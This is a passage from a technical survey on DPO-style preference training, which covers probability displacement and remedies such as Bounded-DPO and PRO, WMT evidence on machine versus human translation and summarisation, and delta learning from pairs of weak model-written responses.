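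They then tried three remedies. The first added an SFT term on the preferred responses. The second replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones, each pairing a refusal with a harmful answer. The third kept only the 5% of original pairs whose responses were least similar, about 18 pairs. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma | Llama | Effect on refusals |
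|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on the least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |

Filtering worked best of the methods that used the original data, even though it left the preferred responses much less likely than before training. The models had presumably moved probability to other refusals. A good answer in the data therefore has to differ clearly from the bad one, and this matters more than keeping its exact wording probable. The human-labelled pairs also came from other models, so here distinct off-policy pairs did better than similar on-policy ones, though the human-labelled runs used a lower learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

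### Holding up the preferred response

The most common remedy is to add a likelihood term for the preferred response, as in CPO and Nemotron-4's training. Cho and colleagues object that this term is hard to weight. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, it pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. DPO's push also fades as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, while the weight on the likelihood term stays fixed. In their small Qwen experiment, the combined loss drove the preferred responses towards a probability of 1 and moved the model far from its reference model. With a much smaller weight, the loss behaves like plain DPO.

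Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed a more selective correction, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug*. It subtracts a charge inside the sigmoid, but only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\ -\beta \log \rho(y_w))\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. StalePO's anchor switches on in the same way, but it protects one of the model's own translations. Cho and colleagues point out that above the floor DPO-Positive is identical to DPO, so the model can still reduce the loss by only making the dispreferred response less likely. In a toy task with four possible responses per prompt, DPO-Positive kept the preferred response's probability from falling but sometimes hardly raised it, and responses outside the pair became more likely. With Qwen, however, DPO-Positive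 made the preferred responses more likely, and the trained model stayed close to the reference model.

Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the model can gain by suppression. It replaces the dispreferred response's probability with a mixture of its current probability and its probability under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log(m\,\rho(y_l) + 1 - m)\big)$$

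where $m$ is the current model's share of the mixture, usually 0.5. At that setting the mixture can never fall below half of the reference probability. Wiping out the dispreferred response completely, with the preferred one unchanged, lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659. Any further improvement has to come from the preferred response.

The next table applies the three losses to the two cases from the start of this section, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 5$ and $m = 0.5$.

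| Log-ratios (preferred, dispreferred) | DPO | DPO-Positive | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −3 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.570 |
| −5 and −10 | 0.474 | 2.127 | 0.932 |

Both corrections distinguish cases that DPO treats as equal. Cho and colleagues also proved that with Bounded-DPO, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1 - m$ of its original probability if there is only one pair and the loss never rises. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while some preferred responses drop below that fraction.

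The practical gains are modest. The table gives scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

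Bounded-DPO has the best result in every column, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once and IFEval has 541 prompts, so differences of about a point could be chance.

### A penalty that weakens in both directions

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, trace the problem to the logarithm in the loss. SFT's push on a token weakens as the token becomes likely, but gradient ascent keeps pushing down a token that is already unlikely. DPO reduces the penalty as the model comes to favour the good response over the bad one, which works badly when the two are almost identical. In their example, two lines of arithmetic differ in one digit, and the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If the digits started out equally likely, DPO's weight with $\beta = 0.1$ has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.43, so the penalty remains close to its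 initial strength.

Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss treats every token separately and needs no pairs. If a token has probability $p$ now and $p_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference model, the push on its raw score, before averaging over the length of the response, is

$$\begin{cases} p\,\dfrac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } p < p_{\text{ref}} \\[2ex] 1 - p & \text{if } p \ge p_{\text{ref}} \end{cases}$$

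The push is upward for tokens in preferred responses and downward for tokens in dispreferred ones. For an undesired token that starts at probability 0.5, the push shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 as the token's probability falls to 0.01. The push from the NPO loss also shrinks, but it does so as the probability of the whole response falls, at a rate that depends on $\beta$.

BNF does little to restore a preferred response that has already lost probability. If displacement lowers the probability of a token in that response from 0.5 to 0.05, BNF pushes it up with a strength of only 0.05, whereas SFT would apply 0.95. BNF can still make such a drop less likely.

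Mao and colleagues compared it with other methods on three models. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge to compare answers to difficult user requests, and CRUX tests reasoning about code.

| Training | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K | CRUX | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 78.5 | 38.1 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 70.5 | 31.8 | 56.4 |
| CPO | 44.9 | 79.2 | 38.7 | 63.5 |
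| BNF | 52.1 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 61.4 |

DPO gained the most in conversation and lost the most in reasoning. CPO, which has a likelihood term, protected reasoning but achieved only a third of DPO's conversational gain, and BNF fell in between. The likelihood term doesn't explain all of this, because SLiC-HF also has one and lost 12 points on GSM8K. The trade-off also varied by model. On Gemma-2-9B, DPO improved conversation without lowering its GSM8K score, and on Mistral-7B, BNF did worse on GSM8K than either DPO or CPO.

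To test unpaired data, the researchers randomly hid one response from every pair. BNF still raised Llama's Arena-Hard win rate to 48.4%, compared with 52.1% with training on the full pairs. About half of the remaining responses were good, so this did not test learning from bad answers alone.

### Anchoring everything else

Proximalised preference optimisation (PRO) makes the responses outside the pair part of the loss. Guo and colleagues showed that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible comparisons, has the same gradient as a sum of two parts:

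$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \cosh\left(\frac{\beta \log \rho(y_1) - \beta \log \rho(y_2)}{2}\right)\right]$$

In the first part, $s(y)$ is the share of comparisons that a response $y$ wins, minus one half. This part raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones individually. The second part is a regulariser, a term that limits change. It is zero when the probabilities of two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have changed by the same factor, and it grows as the two factors diverge.

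The regulariser doesn't depend on which response people preferred, so it could cover every response the model might write. Ordinary DPO calculates it only for the labelled pair, which is why the probabilities of both responses can fall together without penalty. Guo and colleagues proved that with the full version, the probabilities of all unlabelled responses change by the same factor. At the optimum, the probabilities of good responses change by a larger factor than this, and those of bad responses by a smaller one.

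Nobody can list every response, so PRO groups the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses, which takes almost no extra computation. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so the hyper response's probability stays very close to 1 throughout training. In practice, the regulariser therefore compares each labelled response's probability with its starting value. Before weighting, these comparisons add up to 0.016 for log-ratios of +2 and −3, and 0.151 for −5 and −10, so the loss now penalises a collapse of both responses.

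On Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's stayed steady. Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and compared each method's best result across several values of $\beta$. PRO trained on pairs scored 29.0 on IFEval and DPO scored 19.2, but the two scored about the same on several other tests.

PRO also accepts single responses marked as desired or undesired, but it needs at least some desired responses to compare with the undesired ones. The score for a single response is its label minus the average label, so if every response is undesired, every score is zero and the first part of the loss disappears.

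Training may not need many good answers. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desired responses from Anthropic's HH data and trained Pythia on the rest. With the settings that had worked on the full data, PRO produced a model that wrote repetitive, meaningless text and won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. KTO reached 22.6%. Making PRO's regulariser seven times stronger raised its win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the 53.4% it had achieved with all the data, though the extra tuning may account for that lead. With 99% of the undesired responses discarded instead, PRO reached 48.9% without this change. PRO could therefore learn mostly from bad answers, but it depended much more on strong regularisation to keep the model close to the original.

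### When displacement does no harm

Preferred responses can become less likely for purely arithmetic reasons. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts the argument that the average of $\log \rho(y)$ over responses drawn from the reference model can never be positive, because it equals minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training shifts them to 0.8 and 0.2. The average log-ratio falls to −0.22, although no bad answer has become more likely. Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, which makes those responses typical of the reference model and a later fall more likely. A fall isn't inevitable for every dataset, though, because preferred responses are a selected group. In Razin and colleagues' human-labelled data, the preferred responses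 became more likely.

A fall in the preferred response's probability can even be desirable if that response is only the better of two poor ones. Dhaipule and colleagues deliberately lowered the probability of both responses for this reason, and their translations improved once they added an anchor. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there. DPO's high conversational scores in Mao and colleagues' comparison fit that view, although they don't show which responses gained probability.

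*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) comes closer to a positive case for the penalty. It splits DPO's update into the part that raises the probability of preferred responses and the part that lowers the probability of dispreferred ones (the penalty), and measures whether each moves the model towards a chosen endpoint. On material unlike the training data, the first part moved the model towards the endpoint early in training while the penalty moved it away, but later the penalty began to help. The paper suggests that this may be part of why DPO generalises to new material better than SFT. On material like the training data, the penalty had no clear effect of this kind.

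Work from 2026 has focused more on reducing displacement than on working out when to allow it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where penalties make errors grow fastest, and proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* instead weakens the penalty on the dispreferred response. The refusal experiment suggests that sampling new responses from the trained model is a more direct check than measuring the preferred response's log-probability, which fell both when refusals collapsed and when they increased. The samples show what has replaced the penalised responses.

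## Whether models now translate and summarise better than people

Keeping a good answer in the loss helps only if a good answer is available. Wang and colleagues assume in their survey that models now supply better answers than people do, at least for translations and summaries. For translation, the evidence so far has come mostly from automatic metrics, including Xu and colleagues' comparison on FLORES-200. Results from human judges are more mixed.

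"Better than people" can mean three things. A model may beat the human text in a dataset, which could be a careful translation or a line typed under a Reddit post. It may beat a paid professional working under ordinary conditions. Or it may beat the best expert, given plenty of time and a colleague to check the result. A developer choosing training targets needs only the first claim to be true, because the model's output would replace the dataset text. The survey's phrase "surpassed human performance" sounds like one of the stronger claims.

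### How a human translation gets a rank

WMT's organisers commission reference translations from professional translators. Annotators mark errors in these the same way they do in the competing systems' output, so the human reference gets a score and a rank like any other entry.

One of the two methods annotators use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which they highlight each error and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then turns the errors into penalty points. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) assigns 1 point to a minor error, 5 to a major one, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error and 25 to text that isn't a translation at all. A paragraph with one major mistranslation, two minor errors of phrasing and a misplaced comma therefore gets 7.1 points.

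Error span annotation (ESA) is simpler. Annotators highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, without categorising it, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score more reliable than one based on a general impression.

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) ranked the entries by average score and tested whether the differences were statistically reliable. Each entry's rank is a range, such as 4–6, that extends up and down the list until the test finds a reliable difference from that entry. Entries with overlapping ranges form a cluster, so a human reference can be in the winning cluster without having the highest average.

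### The human reference from 2022 to 2024

Kim and colleagues examined the human reference translation in three years of WMT's MQM data. The table shows the reference's rank by average score and the share of its segments in which annotators marked at least one error. English–German had two human references in 2022 and 2024.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of human reference | Segments with an error |
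|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30% and 36% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 42% and 48% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 32% |

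A human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Kim and colleagues conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available. But English–German is the only pair with data for all three years, and the Chinese–English reference already ranked near the bottom in 2023.

The margins in 2024 were also small. The best system beat the human reference by 0.13 points per segment for Japanese–Chinese, 0.27 for English–German and 0.43 for English–Spanish. The largest gap is equivalent to slightly less than one extra minor error in every two segments.

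The official results for 2024 were more favourable to human translators. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used ESA and found the human reference in the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs. One of the references outside the winning cluster, for English–Hindi, was known to be poor. The two results are compatible, because a reference can trail the top system by a margin too small to be reliable. So in most pairs the human reference was about level with the best systems.

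The shares of segments with errors are hard to compare across language pairs. Three annotators marked each segment of the 2022 English–Chinese data, so they were more likely to find an error. The pairs with the highest shares also had the most marked errors in the machine translations, so Kim and colleagues attribute part of the variation to how strict the annotators were. The median of the nine pairs is about 40%, although the paper reports 31.8%. Many of these errors were minor issues of style or punctuation.

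Some errors in the human references would matter in a training target, though. Every set of references contained invented or added content, and annotators rated about half of these cases as major. In the three datasets with a separate category for wrong names, these made up 3% to 15% of all errors in the human references.

### Fifteen language pairs in 2025

WMT25 used harder texts. For news, social media and speech, the organisers used a model to predict how difficult each document would be to translate and kept the hardest. Translation agencies produced human references for 15 of the 16 language pairs. The table compares each reference with the highest-scoring machine system for that pair. Scores are ESA averages, except for the two pairs marked with an asterisk, whose scores are MQM penalties (closer to zero is better).

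| Language pair | Rank of human reference | Its score | Best system's score | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 | Translators |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 83.1 | 78.8 | Translators |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 | Translators or linguists |
| Japanese–Chinese* | 1 | −3.5 | −4.4 | Translators |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 78.5 | 77.0 | Paid crowd |
| English–Korean* | 1–3 | −1.9 | −2.5 | Translators |
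| English–Bhojpuri | 2–3 | 92.6 | 94.9 | Paid crowd |
| English–Maasai | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | Paid crowd |
| English–Czech | 3–4 | 84.5 | 88.7 | University |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4–6 | 90.1 | 92.9 | University |
| English–Ukrainian | 5–8 | 87.3 | 90.3 | Paid crowd |
| English–Serbian | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 | Paid crowd |
| Czech–German | 9–12 | 82.8 | 90.7 | University |
| English–Russian | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 | Paid crowd |
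| English–Chinese | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 | Translators or linguists |

The human reference was in the winning cluster in six language pairs and well below the best system in several others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, and equalled or beat the human reference in ten pairs.

The number of speakers doesn't explain the order. People had a clear lead in Icelandic and Estonian, which have relatively few speakers, but also in Japanese. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect and scored close to zero, although GPT-4.1 came within two points of the human reference. The Maasai result is not very informative, since even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100.

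Speech was the hardest domain for the best systems, probably because they usually worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The top English–Estonian score was 71.0 for speech and 96.8 for fiction. The fiction scores may overstate how well the systems translate fiction in general, because the English source was an amateur story from a fan fiction site that the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues add that a translation can lose the author's voice and still score well when scores are based on error counts.

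### Who the annotators were

The last column of the table shows another pattern. In the six pairs where the annotators were professional translators or linguists, the human reference reached the winning cluster five times. In the nine pairs judged by a paid crowd or by university staff and students, it did so only once. (The crowd workers were bilingual native speakers with good records on the platform, and the university group included linguists.)

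The language pairs where machines won most clearly often had the less specialised judges. This doesn't prove that professionals are better at recognising good human work, because the two groups judged different languages and the references came from different agencies. Czech–German and English–Czech also each had a single annotator.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) found that the official annotators of English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25 missed most of the errors that experts marked. Professional linguists annotated 600 of the translations. The official annotators found 12% of the errors that an expert had marked, while another expert found 47%. For severe errors, the figures were 27% and 65%. Most of what the official annotators did mark was right.

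Missed errors could favour either side. A hurried annotator may overrate a machine translation that reads smoothly but changes the meaning, and prefer it to a slightly awkward but accurate human one. Popov and colleagues did not rerank the human references, so their data cannot show whether the 13-point gap for Russian would shrink. The gap is large enough that I would not expect it to vanish.

A translation researcher re-annotated 40 English–Serbian documents for the WMT25 organisers, partly because the official annotators had sometimes marked whole passages as errors for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Gemini 2.5 Pro still beat the human translation on both overall score and error rate, but the human translation did better than in the official ranking and was about level with the next two systems. The researcher also marked exceptionally natural passages, which the ordinary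 scoring does not reward. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's.

### The 2026 results

WMT26 changed what counts as a human reference. Before the campaign, WMT (2026) announced that it would encourage translators to correct machine output, and that many language pairs would have no human reference. The released data lists translations from scratch and post-edited translations separately.

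Kanojia, Lo and colleagues recalculated the rankings from this data for 16 language pairs and 44 entries (*In the Blind*, 2026). Human translation from scratch had the highest average ESA score. Post-editing came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did. Each spoken document was a single segment, while a software document could have up to 37, so counting by document gives speech much more weight.

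This first place is weaker evidence than it looks, because human translations were available for only six of the 16 pairs and annotators scored different texts from different systems. Kanojia and colleagues therefore treat the overall rankings as descriptive only.

Their own entry allows a fairer comparison. It consisted of machine translations picked mostly by a quality estimation metric, and annotators scored it in all 16 pairs. On shared segments, it trailed human translation from scratch by 5.7 points. In the six pairs with human entries, it trailed the average of six strong systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, by about 5.3 points when each pair is weighted by its number of segments, so people and these systems were roughly level. Counting by document, it trailed the human translators by 11.3 points and the systems by about 8.8, which gives people a modest lead. These comparisons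 are rough because the segments only partly overlap.

Speech probably accounts for much of that lead. On the segments used in the comparison, human translation from scratch scored 83.4 for speech and 83.8 for everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those with video or screenshots. Machines did better on other material, and even Kanojia and colleagues' entry matched human translation from scratch on software text and human post-editing on news, with margins of error of two to three points.

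### What the metrics miss

The automatic scores would have led to a different conclusion. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that grades translations without a human reference. The model gave human post-editing, in which people correct a machine's draft, the best average rank, 1.3, but placed human translation from scratch mid-table, at 13.3. This may be because it penalised translators who worked from scratch for departing further from the structure of the source.

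Older metrics have trouble even telling good machine translations apart. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared several metrics' rankings of eight WMT25 translations of each source text with the human scores. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The best metric, KIWI-XXL, reached only 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian. Language models comparing translations in pairs did better, with the best reaching 0.23 and 0.31.

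Human scores are noisy too, and the annotators for these two pairs agreed only weakly with each other, so no metric could match their scores perfectly. Still, the language models matched them much better than KIWI-XXL did. This weakens the metric evidence for the premise, because Xu and colleagues had used KIWI-XXL both to compare GPT-4 with human references and to choose CPO's training targets.

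When Kanojia and colleagues used metrics to choose among 26 machine translations of each document, about 145 of the 3,277 chosen translations were in the wrong language. Most of these were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Anyone using such a metric to pick training targets would need to check the language separately.

Kim and colleagues tested metrics that use a human reference. They took 705 post-edited translations from English into each of German, Chinese and Korean. They damaged these in seven ways, such as adding typos, reversing a negation or swapping a name, then scored the same machine translation against the clean and damaged versions. A sound metric should give a higher score with the clean version.

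The newer metrics usually scored the undamaged version higher. XCOMET scored the damaged version higher in 8% of cases and MetricX, a similar metric from Google, in 7%. chrF and BERTScore, which compare the wording of two texts, did so in 15%. The metrics failed most often on swapped names, with rates of 27% for XCOMET, 23% for MetricX and 98% for chrF. When only a few names in a text changed, XCOMET's failure rate rose to 38%.

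Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a swapped name. That is too strong for XCOMET and MetricX, which scored the clean version at least as high as the altered one about three quarters of the time. The chrF result is also strange, because putting a wrong name into the reference should reduce its overlap with a correct translation. Instead, the average chrF score rose by 43 points out of 100, and it rose most when the fewest names changed. This rise may have little to do with names, since GPT-5.5 wrote the altered versions and may have made them closer to the machine translations in other ways.

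They also tested natural errors, using the two English–German references from 2024. They treated one as the translation to be scored and kept the 288 segments where it had no marked errors. XCOMET's average score was 0.961 when the other reference was clean and 0.910 when it had errors. But KIWI-XXL's score fell slightly more, from 0.963 to 0.895, although it doesn't use a reference. The segments with faulty references were probably harder, so the drop in XCOMET's score is not good evidence that the faulty references affected its scores.

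### Summaries

The claim that models summarise better than people goes back to Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts using people's choices between pairs of summaries. The human summaries in the dataset were the "TL;DR" lines that posters had added to their own posts.

Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, won 43% of its comparisons with them. The smaller model's summaries tended to be longer than the human ones, which helped them, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of comparisons after the researchers adjusted for length.

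These models were tiny by current standards, so the result reflects the dataset as much as the models. Someone adding a line to a Reddit post isn't trying to write a complete summary for strangers. The researchers found a similar weakness in CNN/Daily Mail, a widely used news dataset, where raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. Since copying three sentences can beat these summaries, beating them isn't enough to show superhuman summarisation.

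*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Tianyi Zhang, Faisal Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) found that many summaries in existing datasets were poor, which had made earlier comparisons misleading. For a fairer comparison, the researchers hired freelance writers to produce new summaries of news articles and had people compare them with summaries by an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Overall, the raters considered the two about equally good, although individual raters had clear preferences. The writers paraphrased more, while the model copied more of the article's wording.

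Later that year, Pu, Gao and Wan went further in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news, dialogue and source code, and also write summaries in a different language from the source. Human raters generally preferred the models' summaries to the human ones, and the models' summaries less often contained claims missing from the source. However, the human summaries were written in much the same way as those in existing datasets, so the results are better evidence that models outperform dataset summaries than that they outperform professionals.

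Raters' preferences can also fail to reflect errors that matter to specialists. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether 4,900 summaries written by ten models drew broader conclusions than the scientific texts they summarised. For instance, if a trial found that a drug "was effective" in its participants, a summary stating that the drug "is effective" extends the finding to everyone.

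Between 26% and 73% of summaries by GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 contained overgeneralisations. Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. For a set of medical articles, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as summaries written by experts for a medical journal's digest service.

These results are compatible with the news studies, because a reader can easily see whether a news summary is clear and covers the main points, but noticing an unjustified change of tense requires some knowledge of how medical evidence works. Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, so the error rates may no longer hold. The difference between what general readers prefer and what experts find when they check still matters when choosing training targets, because a model trained on fluent summaries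 with inflated conclusions would learn to inflate them too.

### Dataset text, professionals and experts

The claim that models do better than the human text in datasets has the best support. Models beat Reddit users' own summaries in 2020, and they now beat the commissioned human reference in many WMT language pairs. For written text in languages such as Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian, replacing an average human reference with output from a strong current model would probably improve the training target. The 2025 results for Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese suggest the opposite, as do the 2026 results for speech. Even in languages where replacement would help on average, always replacing the human text would discard some translations that are better than the model's.

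Whether models beat paid professionals depends on the conditions. The WMT translators were professionals, so their loss to a system is some evidence that models can, subject to the doubts about the annotators. But much professional work now starts from a machine's draft. *LocQE* (2026) tested English–German localisation, the adaptation of a company's text for another market. Annotators preferred the final human post-edit 61% of the time and the machine translation 14% of the time, so people still added something in that setting. Dhaipule and colleagues' post-edits were worse than a newer model's output on most measures, but they were corrections of older systems' drafts.

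Having a person correct a machine translation doesn't always give the best result either. In the WMT26 data, post-edited segments had fewer marked errors than human translations from scratch (0.81 per segment, compared with 1.22), but the number of major errors was slightly higher (0.36, compared with 0.30). Translators working from a fluent draft may fix small errors but overlook serious ones.

For summaries, the closest comparison with paid professionals is the freelance writers, who roughly tied with a model that is now several generations old. A current model would probably do better on short news articles, but that is much less certain for medical research, where the expert summaries were more careful.

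None of the translation results show that models beat the best experts. WMT's two English–German references ranked sixth and ninth in 2024, so the choice of translator can move the human entry by several places. Kocmi and colleagues note that WMT translations are not necessarily checked as thoroughly as sworn or published literary translations. Testing whether a model can match that work would require judges who reward good writing as well as penalise mistakes, because under ESA or MQM a flat translation and a brilliant one can both get nearly full marks if neither contains an error.

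## What happens when models learn from model-written targets

Model-written translations can teach a model little, or teach it unwanted habits, even when they are better on average than the human translations in a dataset.

### Training towards human answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite assumption to the survey's. Its method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), always treats the human answer as preferred and the model's own answer as dispreferred. In each round, the model answers prompts from an SFT dataset and trains on the resulting pairs with what is in effect the DPO loss. The new model becomes the reference model for the next round and generates new dispreferred answers.

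If preferred responses come from a distribution $p_w$ and dispreferred ones from $p_l$, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Chen and colleagues proved this for SPIN, where $p_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are both the current model. With $\beta = 1$, the two cancel and the new model reproduces the human distribution exactly. Once the model matches that distribution, the ratio is 1 for every response and training no longer changes the model. Each response is then as likely to be preferred as dispreferred, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel on average.

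This stopping point is a drawback when the human answers are worse than the model's. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, but only 60% of the human answers are correct. The ideal update with $\beta = 1$ would lower the model's accuracy to 60%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits performance.

The SPIN experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by OpenAI's models. Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2, so the gains shrank much as the theory predicts. Another pass of SFT on UltraChat, without SPIN, lowered the average from 58.1 to 57.2. The experiment shows that a model can get more out of a fixed set of good answers by contrasting them with its own, but it doesn't test human answers.

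### Two weak answers and the difference between them

In the formula above, $p_w$ doesn't have to be better than the model in training. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 50% of its answers, the writer of the preferred responses does so in 30%, and the writer of the dispreferred ones in 20%. Imitating the preferred responses would pull the model towards 30%. The ideal DPO update with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the model's odds of sound reasoning by about 1.7, raising its rate from 50% to 63%.

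In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a pair of weak responses can improve a stronger model if one is reliably better than the other. They first tested this with the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to count. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on the reversed pairs reduced it to 1.1. The model evidently learned from the pairs to write more or fewer headings, without learning a target number.

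The main experiment used Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had built their preference data from the outputs of models with up to 72 billion parameters, and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred response from one small model and every dispreferred response from a smaller model in the same family, without judging individual pairs. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks and two of the individual scores.

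| Preference data for DPO | Preferred writer's own average | Trained model's average | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 after SFT) | – | 57.2 | 71.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 72.5 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 42.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 80.4 | 42.6 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the expensive one. Some of the gain is less surprising because Qwen 2.5 3B was weak only on average, and its mathematics score of 63.1 was twice that of the student model it was helping to train. The instruction-following result is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the student improved from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval even though Qwen scored only 64.0.

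Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression. Two weak teachers each point partly in the wrong direction, but subtracting the weaker one from the stronger leaves a vector that points towards the truth. In a model with many dimensions, the teachers' errors are usually unrelated to the student's, so they do little harm. If the student is 80% accurate and the model has more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve the student. However, the proof assumes the teachers are drawn at random, and two language models from the same company may share errors or differ in systematic ways.

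A difference in quality did not always help. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, larger gaps gave better results until the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model to the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse. Both the preferred and rejected responses became less probable in those runs, and Geng and colleagues suggest that training was suppressing answers much better than the student's own. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) also reports that preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model to its 3-billion version lowered a student's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points.

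### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning for its Olmo 3 reasoning models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The developers therefore used the same kind of text as the preferred response in each pair, and reasoning by the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one. DPO on such pairs, for up to 200,000 prompts, improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks. The model also gained more from reinforcement learning after DPO than straight after SFT.

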